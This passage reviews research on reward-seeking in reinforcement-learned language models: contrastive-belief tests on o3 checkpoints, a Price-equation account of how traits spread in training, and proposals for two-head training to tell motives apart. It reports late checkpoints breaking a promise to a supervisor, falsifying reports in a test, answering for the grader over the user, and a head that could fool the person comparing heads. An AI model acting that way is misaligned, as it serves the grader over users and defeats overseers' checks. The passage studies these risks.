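
The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement-learning run of o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The experiment trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding features, six pairs of authorities and two directions per pair.

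Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. The trend was strong on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. Results changed little when the conflict did not involve the grader, such as one between users and the leadership, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents.

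Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Grader gap |
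|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. In a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

After reading that the grader rewards finishing, the late model broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any of the documents, so by default it behaved much like a model with this belief. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below the starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, which is one reason to compare the two copies with each other rather than with the original model.

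*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' own summary, describes a simpler case. A user asked a checkpoint from late in training for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and returned 4.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning made this model more sensitive to what it believed about grading. However, they come from unfinished versions of one model, tested on programming tasks and a few moral dilemmas, and safety training might have changed the outcome. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. This was one person's course project,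 but it counts against assuming that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers. The amount and kind of training may matter.

The test also cannot distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval as a way to avoid modification and pursue something else later. Both would follow the grader in these experiments. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks. A list that contains only "serve the developers" and "please the grader" may therefore omit plausible motives.

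### Which motives spread during training

Simplicity bias helps explain which rule a classifier learns. In reinforcement learning, what a policy learns also depends on its own outputs, because it trains on them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success.

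In a simplified case, training raises or lowers the probability of each output in proportion to its reward. If a share p of the outputs has some trait, and outputs with and without it earn average rewards R₁ and R₀, one round of training changes the share by

p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀) / (average reward of all outputs).

Suppose 10% of outputs contain reasoning about the grader and score 0.8 on average, and the rest average 0.5. The overall average is 0.53, so the share of outputs with such reasoning rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 / 0.53, or about 5 percentage points, to about 15%.

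The formula implies that a trait can spread without causing any reward, if it tends to occur in outputs that earn more for other reasons. This is the "hitchhiking" in the paper's title. In a simulated policy whose reward depended only on the quality of each action, traits that accompanied good actions became more common and traits that accompanied poor ones became rarer, as the formula predicted. The formula also implies that if no output shows a trait, p is zero and the trait cannot spread, however much reward it would earn. Training can therefore select only among motives that the model already acts on at least occasionally.

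*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with total compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each environment has a local habit that earns reward only there, while seeking reward works in all of them but starts out 100 times rarer than any local habit. Suppose also that if a strategy helps at every step, training as a whole multiplies its weight by 1,000. With one environment, both strategies grow by a factor of 1,000, so the local habit stays 100 times more common. With three environments, each local habit gets a third of the training and grows by the cube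 root of 1,000, which is 10, so reward-seeking catches up. With ten, each local habit only doubles, and reward-seeking ends up about five times more common than each of them.

*Physics of RL* had reached a similar hypothesis with an earlier toy model. In that model, more diverse training could always offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, so that reward-seeking still dominated at the end.

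If the prediction holds for full-sized models, varied training, a standard remedy for underspecification, weakens the local habits that compete with reward-seeking. Such training can separate local habits from the intended goal, as randomly placed coins did in CoinRun, but it never separates reward from what the grader rewards.

### What disagreement training on motives would require

Højmark and colleagues measure which motive guides a model. DivDis would instead train a model to represent both motives so that someone could choose between them. Applying DivDis or ACE here would require source tasks on which the grader and the developers agree, and target tasks on which the model believes they disagree. Two heads, or two small sets of added weights, would learn to do the source tasks equally well but act differently on the target tasks. A person would then keep whichever one acted as the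 developers wanted.

Ordinary user requests would make poor target data because the two motives lead to the same reply on most of them, so the mix rate would be close to zero. The documents used in the contrastive test could be used to create conflicts between the motives without giving any reward in those cases. For example, if a pair of heads were trained on the promise task, one could learn to keep the promise and the other to break it when the model believes that the grader and the leadership want different things.

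The CoinRun agent apparently did not represent the coin at all, but Højmark and colleagues expect capable language models to have distinct concepts of the user, the developer and the grader, because each matters to the model's situation. If so, heads could separate by these concepts without first having to learn a new one.

But the heads could also disagree in easier ways. One might learn to treat the invented documents as true and the other to ignore them, or the two might differ in how cautious they are with unfamiliar tools. On some tasks, the models also seldom recalled the documents. When they don't, the two motives are likely to lead to the same action again, and pressure to disagree would reward irrelevant differences, as it does with photographs when the mix rate is low.

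Daniels and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty in their work on measurement tampering because they knew in which direction the two hypotheses could conflict. A similar constraint might help here, for instance training one head toward the grader's preference and the other toward the developers'. This would work only where both preferences are known, and a person would still have to check that each head follows the same motive elsewhere.

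To a reward-seeking head, the person comparing the heads is another grader, a problem that does not arise with cows and camels. If the head recognizes the comparison, it can keep its promise and look the same as the head with the intended motive. The comparison is informative only if the head believes, when it acts, that someone else's approval counts.
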